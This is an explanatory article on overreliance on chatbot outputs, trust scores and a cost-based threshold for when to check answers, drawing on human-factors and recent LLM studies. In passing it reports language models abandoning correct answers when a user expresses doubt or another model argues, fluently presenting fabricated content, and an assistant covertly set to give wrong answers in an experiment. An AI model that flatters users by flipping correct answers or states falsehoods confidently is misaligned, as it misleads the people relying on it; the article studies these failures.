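# Overreliance on the outputs of large language models, and trust scores as a threshold for acting on them unchecked

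## What overreliance is and what a trust score claims

Overreliance on a large language model means acting on an output that is wrong, or acting on the model's outputs more readily than their accuracy warrants. A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them about medicines, contracts, tax returns and broken code. Other software also uses their output, sometimes without anyone reading it first. Much of that output is right, but wrong output often looks the same. One proposed remedy is a trust score, a public number that lets people skip checking only if it is high enough.

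Suppose a worker loses her job and wants to contest the dismissal. She asks a chatbot how long she has to file a claim and gets a tidy paragraph that gives a deadline of sixty days and lists the documents to attach. The statutory deadline is twenty-one days. She files on day forty, and the tribunal rejects the claim as late.

Saying that she trusted the chatbot is too broad, because it doesn't separate her attitude from what she did. *Trust* is an attitude, the belief that a system will serve one well under uncertainty. *Reliance* is a behaviour, acting on a system's output, as she did when she planned her month around the sixty days. She skipped *verification*, or checking, which means testing an output against something other than the system that produced it before acting on it. She could have used the tribunal's website for this.

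In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on people who work with machines, Lee and See (2004) describe a sequence in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, which shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust, as an attitude, therefore guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, and a student who distrusts a chatbot may still paste in its answer because an essay is due. A displayed trust score can directly influence only beliefs, the first step in the sequence, whereas a rule about when to check applies to the behaviour itself.

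Real cases are less clear-cut than the invented one. In *Mr Branden Deysel v Electra Lift Co*, Australia's Fair Work Commission considered a dismissal claim filed 919 days late. According to HCAMag's *FWC slams AI-generated application after ChatGPT-drafted dismissal claim*, the worker had used ChatGPT to draft the application and had followed its legal advice, and the Commission called the proceedings "hopeless". But he blamed the delay on not knowing his rights and fearing retribution, so his reliance on the chatbot helps to explain why he filed a hopeless claim but not why he filed it late.

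The opposite error is *underreliance*, which means rejecting or redoing an output that was right. If the chatbot had correctly answered twenty-one days and the worker had instead trusted a colleague's guess of sixty, she would have missed the same deadline. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on people who search for information through chatbots, notes that researchers have studied underreliance less than overreliance and that it can do as much harm.

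Overreliance can also be judged by outcome or by strategy, and the two standards can give different results. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about fifty papers, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu take this distinction from Fok and Weld. A person overrelies by the outcome standard whenever she accepts an output that turns out to be wrong. She overrelies by the strategy standard when she accepts an output although she should have expected to do better without it. For example, if a person is right 60% of the time and a system is right 99.999% of the time, she chooses well by following the system when she is unsure. She has still overrelied by the outcome standard in the one case in 100,000 where the system is wrong.

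Most studies judge reliance by its outcome, but according to *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), such measures cannot distinguish a person who relied on a model for good reasons from one who complied blindly. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, treats overreliance as trust that does not match the tool's abilities, regardless of how many hours a person spends using it. A rule about when to check outputs has to judge the user's strategy for relying on them, because it applies before anyone knows the outcome.

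### Origins in research on automation

The vocabulary of overreliance predates chatbots and comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines in places like cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, and disuse is failing to use a machine that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people left operating it. A modern example would be an office that installs a chatbot and lets go of the person who used to check the office's letters.

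Lee and See open with examples of misuse and disuse. The navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. At some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers, which reduced the controllers' potential benefit.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for evidence oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, add that it can persist despite contradictory information. It leads to errors of commission (doing what the aid wrongly recommends) and errors of omission (failing to act because the aid raised no flag). Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training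 nor instructions prevent it. Reminding users to double-check may therefore not be enough. The review predates chatbots, however, so experiments on chatbots are needed to establish whether its findings apply to them.

### What language models change

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at universities, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, argues that measuring and reducing overreliance should become central to how laboratories develop and deploy language models. A ship's navigation system has one job, and a crew can learn how well it does that job. According to the paper, users can't learn a language model's reliability in the same way because it has no fixed task. Its range fosters an illusion that it is competent at everything, and people are bad at inferring from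 its success in one domain how it will do in another. For example, a user who has seen a chatbot summarise a lease well has learned little about whether it can calculate a limitation period.

Language models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, and Passi and colleagues report that users end up treating fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. Fluency is some evidence of accuracy in a human writer, because someone who writes clearly about tribunal procedure has probably dealt with tribunals, but a language model writes clearly about it whether or not what it says is correct.

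Checking an output has also become slow relative to producing it. A chatbot can write a page of code or a two-week itinerary in seconds, but a person may need an hour to check it, which discourages people from trying. The effort required depends partly on the form of the output. Passi and colleagues borrow an example from Fok and Weld in which a user asks whether a maze has a path through it. If the answer is only "yes", she has to solve the maze herself to check it, but if the path is drawn on the picture, she can confirm it at a glance. Similarly, a legal deadline is easier to check when it comes with a link to the relevant section of the statute.

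This also makes reliance harder to measure. In the classic experiment, a "judge" forms an opinion, hears an advisor and then decides. The experimenter measures how often judges switch to the advice or how far they move an estimate towards it. Someone twenty messages into a conversation with a model no longer has an independent first opinion to compare with their decision. Ibrahim and colleagues would therefore look at outcomes in a person's life or work, and define overreliance as relying on the model and not achieving what one wanted. This definition works for career advice or a cover letter, where no answer key exists, but it would also count someone who followed sound advice and still didn't get the job.

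They also reply to the objection that overreliance is rare and the known harms isolated, arguing that valid methods for measuring it have been missing. That is a fair point, but missing measurements support neither side, and the claim that overreliance is common needs its own evidence. They are more persuasive against the objection that better models will make the problem fade. As errors become rarer, they also become harder to detect because the output around them is more convincing.

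### Why "are you sure?" is not verification

The easiest way for a user to check a doubtful output is to ask the chatbot whether it is sure, but this tests the output against the same system that produced it. The model processes the question as more text to respond to. Without a search tool or a database, it can't look anything up, and training on human preferences may have favoured replies that apologise and revise.

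In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) put the question to four models after each had answered 200 mathematics and reasoning problems with known solutions. GPT-5.2's count of right answers fell from 133 to 67, as six wrong answers became right and 72 right ones became wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's count rose from 169 to 174. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 131 to 132, with ten wrong answers becoming right and nine right ones becoming wrong. The results also depended on wording. After "You are wrong!", the Claude model's count fell to 49, while GPT-5.2's fell only to 114. So a changed answer may mean that the original was wrong, or only that the user sounded doubtful. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) shows the effect with two prompts that differ by a single line, in which the user says they are fairly confident that the earlier answer was wrong. The model's verdict is "acceptable" without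 the line and "wrong" with it.

A model repeating its answer is also weak evidence that the answer is right. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested smaller open models on short factual questions, which resemble the deadline case more than mathematics problems do. Of 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had kept when the question was repeated once, further repeats repaired two and opening a fresh chat repaired none. Supplying the correct answer repaired 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't do this. In a related test, a retrieved sentence that contained the answer repaired 67% to 76% of such errors, while one that lacked it repaired at most 12% by Tran's main scoring. Gemini 3 Pro's few repairs are consistent with this, because a mathematics problem, unlike a question about a filing deadline, contains everything needed to work out the answer again.

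Adding a second model does not automatically fix the method. *Who Flips?* (2026) took questions that seven frontier models had answered correctly and gave each model a coherent, machine-written argument for a wrong option. The models then dropped between 20.9% and 80.8% of their right answers, depending on the subject. One model's agreement with another's argument is therefore not a substitute for evidence. A chatbot that responds to "are you sure?" by opening the tribunal's website can provide evidence, as long as someone reads the page.

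### Two kinds of score, and the gate

An *answer-level score* is a number that estimates how likely one output is to be correct. A *published system score* is a public number that summarises how reliable a model or product is over many tasks. Saadat and Nemzer produced both kinds in their study. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, and each rating is an answer-level score. For each model, they then added up the stated confidence on right answers, subtracted the stated confidence on wrong ones, and averaged. The resulting system scores were +69.0 for Gemini 3 Pro, +42.7 for GPT-5.2, +39.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −8.9 for Llama-4-Scout.

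An answer-level score of 0.9 beside "sixty days" would give the dismissed worker a claim about that answer, whereas a published score of 90 out of 100 is a claim about other questions, and its relevance to hers depends on how closely they resemble it. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what an accuracy of 85% on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, could mean to an everyday user. Results on a specific task can be much worse than a general score suggests. PYMNTS's *As Tax Deadline Approaches, Consumers Are Going to AI Before Filing* reports on a New York Times test of four leading chatbots on eight invented tax situations. Even with all the necessary forms, the chatbots miscalculated the refund or bill by more than $2,000 on average.

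Answer-level scores can be judged on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Scores have good *calibration* if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 90% of answers scored 0.9 are right. (Lee and See use "calibrated trust" to mean that a person's trust matches what the machine can do.) *Discrimination* is a score's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. If a chatbot is right on 80% of questions and scores every answer 0.8, its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. If another chatbot scores all its right answers 0.4 and all its wrong ones 0.3, the scores discriminate perfectly, but anyone who reads 0.4 as a probability will reject correct answers.

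A score's name can mislead readers about what it measures. Saadat and Nemzer call their per-model figure a calibration score, but a model that solved 169 of the 200 problems and reported a confidence of 100 every time would earn +69.0, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. A model could therefore reach the best score in the study without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, though this doesn't prove that Gemini 3 Pro did so. Different answer-level scores also don't measure the same thing. Tran recorded four confidence signals on the same conversations, and they moved in different directions after the same user message.

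The *gate* is a rule that nobody may use a model's output unchecked in a consequential decision unless a visible, published trust score reaches a set threshold. A decision is *consequential* if an error would make someone lose health, money, liberty, legal standing or work that is hard to restore. The missed deadline and a tax return both qualify. In CBS News' *AI tools like Gemini and Copilot can't do your tax return*, the tax director Mike Valenti warns that a chatbot may draw on the wrong tax year and that the filer is still responsible to the tax authority for the result. The threshold should depend on how burdensome a check is and how much harm an error would do.

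A gate can pass one answer and hold back the next only if each answer has its own score. A published system score gives one result for the whole product, or at best one for each type of task, so the worker's sixty-day answer would pass or stop along with all the others.

Either way, the gate will make mistakes. A *false pass* is a wrong output that it lets through, and a *false stop* is a right output that it holds back. In Tran's experiment, when Qwen2.5-7B had the option to abstain, it did so on 94% of the stubborn errors, but also on 62% of the answers that had been right both times, which is too many for a good filter. False stops waste checks, and people would probably stop using a gate that kept sending them to check answers that were nearly always right. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, often because designers set the alarm without considering how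 rare the fault is, so that most alarms turn out to be false.

Boredom of that sort doesn't affect an *orchestrator*, which is software, often itself a language model, that assigns work to other models (subagents) and uses their output. If the threshold is in its code, the orchestrator applies it every time. But a clerk might question a sixty-day limit that looks too generous. Unless someone has built an equivalent check into the software, a wrong answer that passes the threshold goes straight into the next step.

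## When acting on an unchecked answer is reasonable

Nobody should check everything a chatbot produces, because some checks take more work than they save. A gate therefore needs a threshold that weighs the work of checking against the loss from mistakes, and four quantities are enough to derive it. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *c* the work a check takes, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *d* the chance that the check finds an error if there is one. Both *c* and *L* must be in the same unit, such as minutes of work.

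A person who acts without checking loses *L* whenever the answer is wrong, so her expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. If she checks, she pays *c* every time, and she still loses *L* when the answer is wrong and the check misses the error. Her expected cost is then *c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*. Relying unchecked is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*L* < *c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*

Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves (1 − *p*)*dL* < *c*. The left side is the average loss that a check would prevent, and the right side is the price of the check. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

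*p* > 1 − *c*/(*dL*)

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and finds 90% of errors. If a wrong formula in a private spreadsheet wastes 20 minutes, then *dL* is 18, *c*/(*dL*) is about 0.28, and the threshold is about 0.72. A wrong filing deadline would harm the dismissed worker much more. If that harm is equivalent to losing 2,000 minutes, or about four working days, *dL* is 1,800 and the threshold is about 0.997. If the chatbot has a 90% chance of being right about each, she can use the formula unchecked but should look up the deadline.

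No single threshold fits both decisions. With this check, a threshold of 0.95 is exactly right only when an error loses the user 111 minutes. Using it for both would mean checking the spreadsheet wastefully and relying on unchecked deadlines when the risk is too high. If an error loses them less than about five and a half minutes, the threshold drops below zero, so checking isn't worthwhile however unreliable the chatbot is.

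Providers face a similar problem when one model serves people with different stakes. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) gives a numerical example in which a false answer causes a loss of 1.5 units for a low-stakes user and 10 for a high-stakes user. A cheap model that is wrong 20% of the time serves this market better than a more expensive one that is wrong 13% of the time only if high-stakes users make up less than about a quarter of the market.

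### When the check is poor or the repair is expensive

A worse check lowers the threshold. If the check finds only 10% of errors, the threshold for the filing deadline falls from 0.997 to 0.975. It falls because the check is less worth its five minutes, not because the chatbot's answer is any safer. The worker may need a better check or a different way to find the deadline.

Low values of *d* are realistic. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge answers to hard science problems without any means of verifying those answers. Participants who saw only the answer rejected a little under half of the wrong answers and 39% of the right ones.

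In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) estimated *d* for one clinician from 38 cases. The clinician matched the expert diagnosis on 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% when working with the AI, which took about a third less time. The AI alone matched it on 36.8%. Under their model, these results imply that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The sample is tiny and the estimate is an illustration, but the threshold ignores the option of doing the task without the AI, which was the most accurate option here.

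An error still takes time to fix after someone catches it. In *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint on measuring the time that AI saves, Lijo (2026) subtracts this repair time from the loss. If repair takes 10 minutes, catching the spreadsheet error saves only 10 of the 20 minutes, so the spreadsheet threshold falls from 0.72 to 0.44, while the deadline threshold barely changes.

Lijo's model also lets people choose how long to check. Each extra minute of searching raises the chance of finding an existing error, but by less than the minute before. A worker who knows the language model's error rate stops when the remaining chance of an error is too small to justify more searching. With a better language model she stops sooner, but the same share of her finished drafts contains an error. Accuracy improves only once the language model is so good that she doesn't check at all. The exact result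 depends on Lijo's assumptions about searching, but it is a reason to doubt that better language models will automatically reduce mistakes in finished work. Making checking easier does reduce those mistakes in his model.

*The Checking Problem* (2026) takes a similar view of regulated firms, where the cost of checking may limit AI use more than the error rate does. It advises buyers to ask vendors whether a system can flag its own errors and whether a reader can trace its citations, since the usual accuracy figure measures neither.

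### Chow's reject rule

The threshold closely resembles a rule that Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines, which could either classify an item or reject it and leave the decision to someone else. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule. If a wrong classification has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.2, the machine should classify only when its best guess has a probability above 0.8. Setting *L* = 1, *c* = 0.2 and *d* = 1 in the threshold formula also gives 0.8. Chow's rule thus corresponds to the case where a rejection always avoids the error, whereas a human reviewer may approve a wrong answer.

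The machine doesn't need the exact probability, because it would classify the item the same way at 0.88 and 0.96. Likewise, a gate only needs to put each answer on the correct side of the threshold. This is easy when the threshold is 0.72, but at 0.997 the gate has to distinguish answers that are wrong one time in 100 from answers that are wrong one time in 1,000.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same idea to when a language model should answer at all. It proposes that tests give one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know", and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. The penalty is 9 points at a threshold of 0.9, and would be 359 at the threshold for the filing deadline. The paper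 concedes that penalties based on real harms are impractical, because harms differ between problems, applications and groups of users.

Alternatively, users could set their own thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to answer or abstain based on a target accuracy stated in the user's prompt. It reports that a single model learned to behave differently for different targets. If that works outside the paper's tests, the worker could ask for 0.997 accuracy on the deadline and 0.72 on the spreadsheet, and no authority would have to publish a common threshold.

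### Appropriate reliance as a decision

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses an outcome-based definition, under which people rely appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a person as overrelying if she starts with the right answer and switches to the AI's wrong one, and as underrelying if she keeps her own wrong answer when the AI is right. If her first answer matches the AI's, the experimenter can't infer whether she relied on the AI.

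With a trust threshold, we judge a person's reliance on an AI by her strategy rather than her results. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds a measure on the same idea. It points out that counting results can produce a contradiction. A person who does worse with an AI than the AI does alone appears to have relied on it too little, yet many of her mistakes may come from accepting its wrong advice, which is usually defined as overreliance. The paper therefore compares her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and follows whichever is likelier to be right, the person or the AI. It then splits her shortfall into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

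Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. An ideal decision-maker could tell which 70 from clues in the questions. If the person instead follows the AI on 70 questions chosen at random, she is right on about 58. Her shortfall is all discrimination loss, because she followed the AI as often as she should have, but not on the right questions. If she had followed it every time, she would have been right on 70.

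In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general instruction to trust the AI less would have helped very little.

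One of the other reanalyses is more favourable to published scores. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews had less discrimination loss when they saw the AI's overall accuracy than when they saw heatmaps explaining its predictions. But the AI consistently outperformed them, so knowing its accuracy mostly gave them a reason to defer to it.

### Why an average score misleads

If a chatbot correctly answers 99.5% of easy questions and 74.5% of hard ones, and 90% of its questions are easy, its average accuracy is 97%. In 1,000 answers, it makes 30 errors on average, 25.5 of them on the 100 hard questions.

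With the same five-minute check that finds 90% of errors, the threshold is 0.944 if an error loses the user 100 minutes and 0.986 if it loses them 400. A user who knows only the average would check no answers in the first case and every answer in the second. The table gives the total expected time lost, in minutes, for 1,000 answers.

| What the user checks | Error costs 100 minutes | Error costs 400 minutes |
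|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Everything | 5,300 | 6,200 |
| Only the hard questions | 1,205 | 3,320 |

Going by the average leads to the better of the first two rows each time, but checking only the hard questions costs about half as much or less. The user must know which questions are hard to do this.

An answer-level score doesn't necessarily provide this information. If the chatbot attaches 0.97 to every answer, its scores are calibrated but don't discriminate, so a gate can only pass every answer or hold every answer back. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, show that such a constant score has zero error on a standard measure of calibration. They also stress that calibration over a whole set of questions doesn't guarantee calibration within subgroups. In this example, the score is 2.5 percentage points too low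 for the easy questions and 22.5 too high for the hard ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces the distinction between calibration and discrimination to DeGroot and Fienberg, who in 1983 separated calibration from what they called refinement.

If scores discriminate only moderately between right and wrong answers, a gate that uses them will also withhold many right answers, and each of these is a false stop. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a model with a 25% error rate and well-calibrated scores. A randomly chosen right answer had a 71% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen wrong one. To cut the error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. When the chance of outscoring was 85%, it still had to withhold about 28%, and the share became negligible only at 95% or more.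 In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, this chance mostly falls between 70% and 85% for real scores on factual questions, which a later section examines.

### One gate, worked through

Suppose a gate screens 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. It flags 68 for review, 30 of them wrong and 38 right. The 38 right answers it flags are false stops, and the 20 wrong answers it lets through are false passes.

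If the reviewers catch all 30 flagged errors, the 20 unflagged errors remain. If they catch only half, 35 remain. Suppose that before the gate existed, people glanced at every answer and caught 40% of the 50 errors, leaving 30. The reviewers would then have to catch two-thirds of the flagged errors to match that casual checking, and if they caught fewer, the gate would leave more errors than before.

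The gate saves time. If a glance takes one minute and a review takes five, glancing at every answer takes 1,000 minutes and reviewing only the flagged ones takes 340. If reviewers catch half the errors, the office saves 660 minutes but accepts five more errors, which is worthwhile only if each extra error loses the office less than 132 minutes. This might be fine for internal meeting notes, but not for tribunal deadlines.

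The threshold formula also applies to the answers that passed. Of these 932 answers, 912 (97.9%) are right. If a check takes five minutes and finds 90% of errors, leaving these answers unchecked is reasonable only if an error causes a loss of less than about 260 minutes. Above that, the office should check them as well, or get a gate that better separates right answers from wrong ones. Much also depends on whether a pass mark makes people stop looking. If they kept glancing at the passed answers and still caught 40% of the errors, 12 errors would get through instead of 20.

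*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies the same trade-off in systems that run a light check on a model's output, then decide whether to run a more intensive one. It measures how often the system accepts wrong outputs, rejects right ones, and runs the intensive check. With a given model and given checks, getting both error rates low enough may require running the intensive check more often. A stricter threshold can't remove that trade-off, but better scores can improve it.

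### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats *p* as known, but in practice someone has to estimate it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates are wrong, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of item. The equivalent for a chatbot would be one threshold for tax questions and another for employment law.

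A user has to check many answers to estimate *p* well enough to stop checking. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule that showing an error rate is below *q* with 95% confidence takes roughly 3/*q* checked answers with no errors. For the filing deadline, where the tolerable error rate is about 0.28%, the user would need about 1,080 clean checks on questions of the same kind. The rule is an approximation that works for small error rates; for the spreadsheet, the exact calculation gives ten. A published score might spare each user this work, which is an argument for publishing scores, but only if the publisher tested similar questions.

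Underestimating the error rate can also do more harm than overestimating it. In Lijo's model, someone who thinks the rate is a tenth of its true value can lose almost five times as much as someone who thinks it is ten times its true value. He tested this on an AI reviewer that could check figures in drafts against company filings, where the true error rate was 30%. When the prompt gave the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When it gave 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. The experiment used a single model whose prompt spelled out the costs, so the result may not carry over to people, but it shows that a reviewer can reason soundly and still let errors through because it was given the wrong error rate.

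The formula also assumes that the person who decides whether to check bears the loss. If a clerk passes the chatbot's deadline on to a client, a mistake might take 20 minutes of the clerk's time in awkward phone calls and 2,000 minutes of the client's. The clerk's threshold is then 0.72 and the client's is 0.997. If the answer has a 90% chance of being right, the clerk gains by skipping a check that the client would want. Huang and colleagues show that this can happen without any bias or mistaken belief. In their model, a more capable AI can leave an institution worse off if its workers are poor at checking, because delegating without a check becomes those workers' best choice. Rewarding checks that the institution can observe reduces the problem. A gate could also help, provided that whoever sets its threshold counts the client's loss. However, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts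 growing pressure to skip checks, with firms deploying unverified output as automation gets cheaper faster than verification.

A single *p* also suits a one-line answer better than a long document. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a document that is equally likely to be clean or to contain two false claims. To be at least 80% sure that it is clean, a checker must verify five claims without finding an error if the document has ten claims, and 40 if it has 80. A useful check therefore takes more work as the output gets longer. In chains of software agents, errors can also pass from one step to the next. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) weighs the resources a stronger check would use against the inherited errors it would remove.

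The formula treats each decision separately, although checking is a skill that people can lose. Ibrahim and colleagues, drawing on others' work, warn that people who let AI do their thinking may lose the ability and motivation to solve problems themselves, along with the ability to judge when to trust the AI. In the formula, a person who is out of practice has a lower *d* and probably a higher *c*. Both changes lower the threshold, so she has reason to check even less, and her skill may decline further. An occasional check that the formula doesn't justify may still be worth doing, because it keeps her in practice and gives her fresh evidence about *p*.

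## Controlled experiments on people given wrong answers

The threshold formula gives the point at which a person should check an AI's answer. Researchers test what people actually do by deliberately giving them wrong AI answers and counting how many people accept them. The most informative experiments also include a group without AI, because some people would make the same mistakes on their own.

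### Puzzles with a secretly wrong assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. In total, 1,372 people took part, including those in a small online replication. Each worked on seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. A puzzle of this type might ask for the price of a biscuit when a coffee and a biscuit cost $3.30 together and the coffee costs $3 more than the biscuit. Many people answer 30 cents, but the biscuit costs 15.

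Participants with AI access could open a chat window that ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, along with a short explanation. Participants decided how much to use the chat, and they typed in the final answer themselves.

Study 1 had 359 participants in a university laboratory. Those with access to an AI assistant consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when the assistant was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. The figures for people with access include puzzles on which they never opened the chat, so the effect was probably larger on the puzzles where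 they did.

Access to the assistant also raised participants' confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale, an increase of 11.7 points. Participants who by chance received wrong answers from the assistant more often were not significantly less confident than the others.

The 79.8% overstates the assistant's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves. Some participants may have thought of 30 cents first and taken the chat as confirmation. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 fewer right answers in every 100, is better evidence that the assistant's wrong answers did harm, since Shaw and Nave assigned people to the groups at random.

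Even so, access to the assistant raised the average score. Participants solved roughly 51% of the puzzles with the assistant, which was right about half the time, and 45.8% without it. Assuming people behaved the same way with a less accurate assistant, access would lower their average score only if the assistant was right less than about 36% of the time.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave use *cognitive surrender* for this behaviour, in which a person adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of their own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about the problem, as when an accountant uses a calculator. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3, which operates outside the brain.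 They intend cognitive surrender to be broader than automation bias, since it describes a person who has stopped deliberating, regardless of what errors follow.

The experiments could not measure whether anyone had stopped deliberating. When a participant consulted an assistant that was wrong, the case counted as surrender if they gave its answer, and as offloading if they overrode it and answered correctly. Across the three studies, 73.2% of these cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading; in the other 7.1%, the participant overrode the assistant but still got the puzzle wrong. However, someone who worked carefully through the puzzle and arrived at the assistant's wrong answer of 30 cents would count as having surrendered, and someone who remembered the puzzle from school would count as having offloaded. The percentages are a sound record of what people answered, but surrender is only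 one possible explanation for those answers.

Differences between participants give the explanation some support. People who reported more trust in AI followed more wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. The first result fits Lee and See's account, in which trust guides reliance. But participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so relying on the assistant may have influenced the ratings.

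### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. On a single puzzle without AI, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who consulted the assistant at least twice, it reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the assistant was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Under the time limit, these people therefore did much better than people working alone when the assistant was right, and much worse when it was wrong. However, they chose to use the assistant often, so they may also have differed from the others in other ways.

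The time limit did not detectably make people less selective about which answers to follow. They followed 74.6% of wrong answers without the limit and 72.3% with it.

In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They overrode 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, though they still followed more than half. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. A good remedy should do both, whereas a general increase in suspicion would have made them reject more right answers too.

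Part of the improvement came from people trying harder at the puzzles. On the one puzzle without AI, the group with money and feedback scored 64.2% and the control group 42.4%. With a wrong assistant, the two groups scored 45.5% and 30.7%. Scores with a wrong assistant were therefore about 19 percentage points lower in the group with money and feedback, and about 12 points lower in the control group. Money and feedback made people better at the task, but there is no sign that they reduced the damage from a wrong assistant.

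The same participants received both money and feedback, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. This matters outside the laboratory, where people often have a lot at stake but seldom get quick feedback. The dismissed worker in the earlier example has a strong reason to get the deadline right, but she learns that hers was wrong only when the tribunal rejects her claim.

### Giving up "I don't know"

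People solving a puzzle have to choose between the assistant's answer and their own, but in most real situations they can also say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this option in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Online text seldom mentions such details, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong.

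In Study 1a, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult it. The AI tool had failed on about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b replaced it with wrong answers that the model had generated earlier. In that study, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it.

In Study 2, with no money at stake, participants' average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Some participants must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, because the number of correct answers would have stayed about the same if the AI had only led people to give wrong answers to questions they would have left blank.

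The researchers then tested conditions with money at stake, in which participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". Answering has a positive expected payoff only if the chance of being right is above 50%. This is the scoring scheme from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with a threshold of 0.5, applied to people. Study 2 explained the rule once, at the start. Study 3 repeated it before every question, and Study 4 also displayed the AI's answer automatically, as many search engines now do. The table gives the share of questions that participants declined to answer.

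| | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Study 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

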